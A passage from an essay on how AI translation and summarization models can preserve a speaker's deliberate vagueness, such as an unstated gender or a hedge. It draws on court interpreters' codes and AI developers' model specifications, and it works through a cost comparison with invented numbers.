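If a model's translations are neutral only 10% of the time, nearly half of those the verifier accepts would still reveal a gender. If training first raised that rate to 50%, 92% of the translations the same verifier accepts would be neutral. Reranking is therefore most useful for a model that has already learned some neutral wording.

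#### Keeping the ability through later training

The results from Scholz and colleagues suggest that training prompts should ask for neutral wording in many different ways, and that the test should use phrasings the model has never seen. The results do not show whether more varied examples would stop a model from memorizing the prompt. A developer who later fine-tunes the model on ordinary translations should add the matched pairs to that data and run the test again, because general benchmarks and translation scores would not reveal that the model had gone back to writing *un amico*.

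## What a model should do: interpreters' codes, developers' guidelines and a rule for choosing

Training can teach a model to leave a detail open, but the developer still has to decide when the model should do so. Court interpreters face the same decision. Courts give them unusually detailed rules because judges and jurors who don't speak a witness's language depend entirely on the interpreter's version.

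### What courts require of interpreters

American courts describe the basic duty in similar terms. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida says interpreters in federal courts must give a complete and accurate version "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". The Alaska Court System says interpreters must keep every element of information in the original.

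The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) applies the duty even to small words. An interpreter should not add "I think" or "probably" to an answer, and should keep any "well" or "to be honest" that the witness used. If a witness says "I, I, I didn't see it", the interpreter should keep the repetitions in English. The interpreter should also keep false starts, because they help the jury judge how certain the witness is. Even turning "yes" into "yes, I did" counts as an addition.

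The Judicial Council also says that ambiguities may be intentional and that interpreters should "strive to retain them if the target language allows". One example is a lawyer's question, "Did you have anything to drink in the car?" "Drink" could mean alcohol or any beverage, and the question could be about what the witness drank or what was in the car. If the interpreter turned it into a question about drinking alcohol, a "yes" would become an admission that the witness may not have meant to make. The interpreter should keep the question open if possible, and the opposing lawyer can object if it is too vague.

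Sometimes the target language doesn't allow this. The English word "child" can mean a son, a daughter or any boy or girl, but some languages require the speaker to specify the gender and the family relationship. The interpreter then has to get the missing information before going on. The Judicial Council's advice for such cases is "do not guess". If a Spanish-speaking witness mentions *pinzas*, which can mean tweezers, pliers or clothespins, and the context doesn't show which, the interpreter tells the judge that the word has several meanings. The judge can then ask the witness which one they meant, or have a lawyer or the interpreter ask. Interpreters refer to themselves as "the interpreter" when they raise the problem, so that the record doesn't attribute their comments to the witness.

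California's manual is more than a decade old, and the Court Interpreters Advisory Panel (2024) has proposed revising it to cover remote interpreting and social media. Iowa has similar rules. Its *Interpreters’ Code of Conduct* (2017) calls for the "closest natural equivalent" of the original message, and a comment in *Code. Prof. Cond. Ct. Inter. & Trans. Canon 1* states that an interpreter should express the speaker's "ambiguities and nuances."

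Interpreters don't always work this way. The Judicial Council acknowledges that interpreters sometimes feel compelled to add what they hear "between the lines", and the UN interpreters in the studies of diplomatic speech added "we" and amplified the theme of solidarity. A model trained to imitate interpreters' recorded output would therefore learn to make some of the additions that the codes forbid.

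### Which of these rules suit a model

A court interpreter's duty to omit nothing can't apply to a summary, and Florida's *Court Interpreters Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) forbids interpreters to summarize. The ban on additions still makes sense for summaries, and it covers lost hedges because deleting "may" strengthens the claim. A summary can leave out a hedged claim entirely, but it should keep the hedge if it includes the claim.

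Asking for the missing detail is also more acceptable in court than elsewhere. A witness normally has to answer relevant questions, so the court can ask whether "child" means a son or a daughter when an interpreter needs to know. Someone who writes "a friend" in a private message has no duty to explain who the friend is or whether they are a man or a woman. A model that copied the courtroom procedure would press the writer for details they are entitled to keep private.

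### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. By itself, that could encourage a model to fill in what a speaker left unsaid. But the new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The warning is about the wishes of the people a model works for, but the same caution makes sense when a model interprets someone else's words.

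Honesty in OpenAI's updated Model Spec means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This counts against guessing silently, as when a model translates "a friend" into Italian as the masculine *un amico*.

A model can be honest without revealing everything it knows. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who wants to change the restaurant for a meal with colleagues and asks ChatGPT to write to them. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and ChatGPT should leave it out of the message. A translator who has learned the friend's gender from a private email is in much the same position.

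Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy example is fairly easy, because a message about a restaurant doesn't need to give a reason. It would be harder if the colleagues' language had no natural way to write the sentence without revealing the private detail.

The Spec also ranks instructions by their source. In the version from OpenAI (2025), the company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, while quoted text has no authority by default. Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged in the new version. So if a user pastes in a stranger's message that includes "please keep this between us", the model doesn't have to treat the request as a command, but it is still good evidence of what the stranger wants. Newsroom America reports that the Spec asks models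 to consider the circumstances of people their work affects and to follow relevant professional norms. Those norms arguably include interpreters' codes.

Some rules in the 2025 version are defaults that a user can override, sometimes just by making a request that implies something else. Preserving vagueness would work well as such a default. Someone who asks a model to make their own cover letter sound more confident has given it permission to remove some hedges, but not to invent qualifications.

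Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as placing more emphasis on character and virtue, and OpenAI's Spec as relying on principles and rules of action. A character-based approach may handle unforeseen cases better, but it also makes the result depend more on how well the model judges a speaker's reasons for holding something back. Under either approach, the model still has to weigh the harm of adding a detail against the harm of leaving it out.

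### Comparing the costs

The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a message mentions "a friend", and the model can either choose a gender in Italian or leave it open. Let *e* be the chance that the model chooses wrongly, *H* the harm of a wrong gender, and *D* the harm of revealing the right one. Resolving then costs, on average,

*C*(resolve) = *e* · *H* + (1 − *e*) · *D*

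Preserving has a different cost:

*C*(preserve) = *A* + *L*

Here *A* is the awkwardness of the neutral wording and *L* is the clarity that the reader loses.

Let *H* be 4, and let *A* and *L* each be 0.5. If the writer had no reason to mention the friend's gender, revealing it does no harm and *D* is 0. If the writer left it out to keep the reader from working out who the friend is, *D* might be 20. The model is wrong half the time if it guesses blindly, and 5% of the time if it has read an email that seems to be about the same friend.

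| | Incidental omission (*D* = 0) | Deliberate omission (*D* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve with a blind guess (*e* = 0.5) | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Resolve with the email (*e* = 0.05) | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| Preserve | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Using the email to fill in the missing detail is the least harmful option when the omission is incidental, but it does even more harm than a blind guess when the omission is deliberate. The email adds to the harm whenever revealing the right detail is worse than stating a wrong one, so a model can do more damage as it gets better at using context.

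The model usually can't determine for certain whether the omission is deliberate. If *q* is the chance that it is, resolving it with the email has an average loss of 0.2 + 19*q*, which exceeds the loss from preserving it once *q* is above about 4%. If the only neutral wording were so clumsy that preserving the omission had a loss of 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 25%. This threshold applies when the source clearly leaves a detail open but the reason is uncertain. The one in the section on training concerned whether the source left a detail open at all.

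The same formula covers promises. Suppose Tom says he might be able to draft a proposal, and the model's notes record that he will. Even if he fully intends to write it, and the model's guess is therefore correct, he can no longer change his mind without letting someone down, and *D* includes that loss.

The weakest part of the calculation is that it adds up harms to different people. The user has to put up with a clumsy phrase, while the friend suffers if the translation reveals too much. A developer might reasonably give the friend's interests extra weight, since the friend has no say in the conversation and the harm to them is harder to undo.

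The comparison also treats each message separately, which understates the case for neutral wording. If a model wrote *una persona amica* only when it suspected that the writer was hiding something, readers who knew this would treat the phrase as a sign of a secret. The driver's hint in the model of bribery protects him only because innocent drivers make the same remark. Similarly, if a model also uses neutral wording when the omission is incidental and the wording sounds natural, readers can't tell which writers are hiding something.

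### An order of action

Before doing anything else, the model should read the rest of the text, because a later sentence may supply the missing detail. California's interpreters likewise stay silent when a lawyer's next questions will probably clear up a confusing answer. If the detail is still open, the costs suggest trying these steps in order:

1. Use neutral wording if it sounds natural. A model can translate "I am happy" with *felice*, keep the word "may", or write "no owner agreed" beside a task. For hedges and unassigned tasks, this step is nearly always enough.
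2. If no neutral wording sounds natural, add a brief note or offer variants, and make clear that they come from the translator.
3. If the output needs a single version, ask the user which one to use.
4. If nobody can answer, choose a form and tell the user that the choice was arbitrary.

Without the label in the second step, a reader who sees "*un amico* or *un'amica*" in the middle of a message may think that the writer typed both. The Judicial Council similarly tells interpreters not to translate a witness's word as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because the jury may think that the witness hesitated between the two. A note to the user avoids this problem and is usually safer than a note in the message itself, which could alert the recipient that there is something to find out.

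In the third step, the model can protect a secret by asking how to word the translation rather than asking for the fact that the writer may be hiding. Instead of "Is your friend a man or a woman?", it can ask, "Italian normally uses a masculine or feminine word here. Which should the translation use, or should it use a longer phrase that avoids the choice?" The user can answer without confirming anything about the friend.

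In the fourth step, the model should choose by a fixed rule and ignore any private information. If it always uses the masculine when nothing else works, and the reader knows this, the reader can't infer the friend's gender from *un amico*. Always using the feminine would hide the gender just as well and would not add to the masculine default. A choice based on the user's email would reveal the friend's gender, even if the model warned that it was a guess.

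Notes come before questions because a note takes a few seconds to read, while a question stops the work and may put the user in an awkward position. Mowshowitz's summary of the new Spec suggests a similar preference, with the model covering the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can and seeking clarification as needed. But when the user is the writer and is about to send something important, a question may be better because they could overlook a note. OpenAI's 2025 version calls for extra care with actions that are hard to undo, and gives sending an email as an example.

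### Harder cases

#### Live speech

On a translated call, offering variants or asking questions is rarely practical, and a spoken note would overlap with the next sentence. That leaves the model to use neutral wording or, if that fails, choose arbitrarily. If the call has a screen, a caption such as "speaker did not specify gender" could appear without interrupting anyone, provided it wouldn't expose a secret.

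Live speech is also full of unfinished sentences. In one of the Judicial Council's examples, a witness says "I went to the … you know" without naming the place. An interpreter may need to know the place to choose the right preposition or pronoun, but must still leave the sentence as incomplete as the original. A translation system for business calls can be less strict. If a speaker says "Dana will, well, may join us later", the system can drop "will" and "well" with little loss to the listener, but it has to keep "may".

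A live system often has to choose a form before it has heard the whole sentence. If it has called a colleague *él* ("he") in Spanish and the speaker then says "she", the system should correct itself and make clear that the mistake was its own. Federal court interpreters must also correct errors they discover. California's interpreters say "interpreter correction" first, so the record doesn't suggest that the witness misspoke.

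#### A patient who needs plain language

Court interpreters may not simplify what they hear, even if they think the listener won't understand it. The listener can ask for a simpler version, but under the rule published by Indiana Courts, the interpreter only passes on the request, and the explanation has to come from the judge or a lawyer. A patient who asks a model to explain a radiology report is making the same kind of request, but the radiologist is rarely there to answer it, so the model has to simplify the report itself.

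Plain language doesn't have to sound more certain. In a medical report, "an opacity that could represent early pneumonia" can become "a cloudy area that could be the start of pneumonia", which keeps the doubt. Adding "you will need another test to be sure" would go further than the report. It may be useful advice, but the model should present it as its own general information and suggest that the patient check it with the doctor.

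Some vague medical instructions are a bigger problem. A patient told to "come back if it gets worse" has to guess what counts as worse, and could wait too long. The clarity lost by keeping the vagueness may then outweigh every other drawback, and the doctor probably didn't want to keep the patient guessing. The model should still report the instruction as the doctor gave it. It can then list common warning signs under a separate heading and tell the patient to ask the clinic which ones apply. If it merged the two, the patient might think the doctor had chosen the list and ignore a symptom that wasn't on it.

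#### A user who asks what the speaker probably meant

A tenant asks a landlord to fix the heating, and the landlord replies, "I'll see what I can do." The tenant asks a model what this means. The tenant wants an interpretation, so just repeating that the reply is vague wouldn't help. The model can explain that the landlord hasn't promised a repair or given a date, that people often use this phrase to avoid committing themselves, and that the landlord may be sincere and waiting to hear from a plumber. It can also suggest that the tenant ask for a date.

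This doesn't settle what the landlord left vague, as long as the tenant can tell the landlord's words from the model's interpretation. The tenant can question a judgement such as "The landlord is probably putting you off". But if a summary included "The landlord refused to fix the heating", that would be a false report, which someone might later quote in a dispute.

A request to interpret doesn't entitle the user to every answer. If a manager pastes in an anonymous complaint and asks who probably wrote it, the model may be able to narrow down the possible writers from style and small details, as in the experiments on identifying anonymous forum users. If it identifies the right person, that person could be fired. The model can help the manager understand what the complaint is about and decline to guess who wrote it. It should also refuse to use anything another person has told it privately,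 even to answer a harmless question.

### Does this help evasive speakers?

Politicians, companies and officials are often vague to avoid blame, and some speakers leave several readings open so that they can later choose the one their audience liked. A model that preserves their wording might seem to help them do this.

Often, though, filling in the gap would help them more. Suppose a company announces that "mistakes were made in the handling of customer data". A summary might say "The company admitted making mistakes with customer data", but the statement doesn't identify who made them. Readers of that summary would credit the company with taking responsibility, though it could still blame a contractor later. "The company said that mistakes were made but did not say by whom" is faithful to the statement and makes the evasion easier to see.

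The model can add a separate comment after translating or summarizing the announcement. It could point out that the company hasn't disclosed how many customers were affected, what data was involved or who was responsible. A reader can check these omissions against the text. If the model also suggests that the company is probably trying to limit its legal liability, it should present that as an interpretation.

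In court, an interpreter translates an evasive answer as it stands and leaves this second task to the lawyers, who decide whether to press the witness. A customer reading a company's announcement has no lawyer to do this, which is a good reason for a model to offer such comments more readily than an interpreter. It should do so mainly when the user has a stake in the missing information. Someone who only wants a menu or a holiday message translated doesn't need a list of everything it leaves out.

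Unrequested comments can also harm people who have good reasons to be vague. If a model tells the recipient of a message that the writer seems to be avoiding the friend's gender, it defeats the purpose of the neutral translation. So the model should comment on missing information that a speaker owes the reader, such as a date, a responsible person or a clear answer, and stay silent about private facts that the reader has no claim to. Some cases are hard to classify. An official who won't identify the colleague who approved a contract may be covering up misconduct or protecting a junior employee from harassment. A model that has only the official's statement can't determine which, but if a user asks, it can say that the statement doesn't identify the colleague.

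Calling a speaker evasive can be unfair in another way when the text is a translation. Japanese routinely leaves out the subject of a sentence. If a model said that the Japanese employee who wrote "document did not send" was avoiding the question of who was responsible, it would be treating this routine omission as a sign of guilt. The model should explain that the sentence alone doesn't show whether the writer had a reason to leave out the subject.
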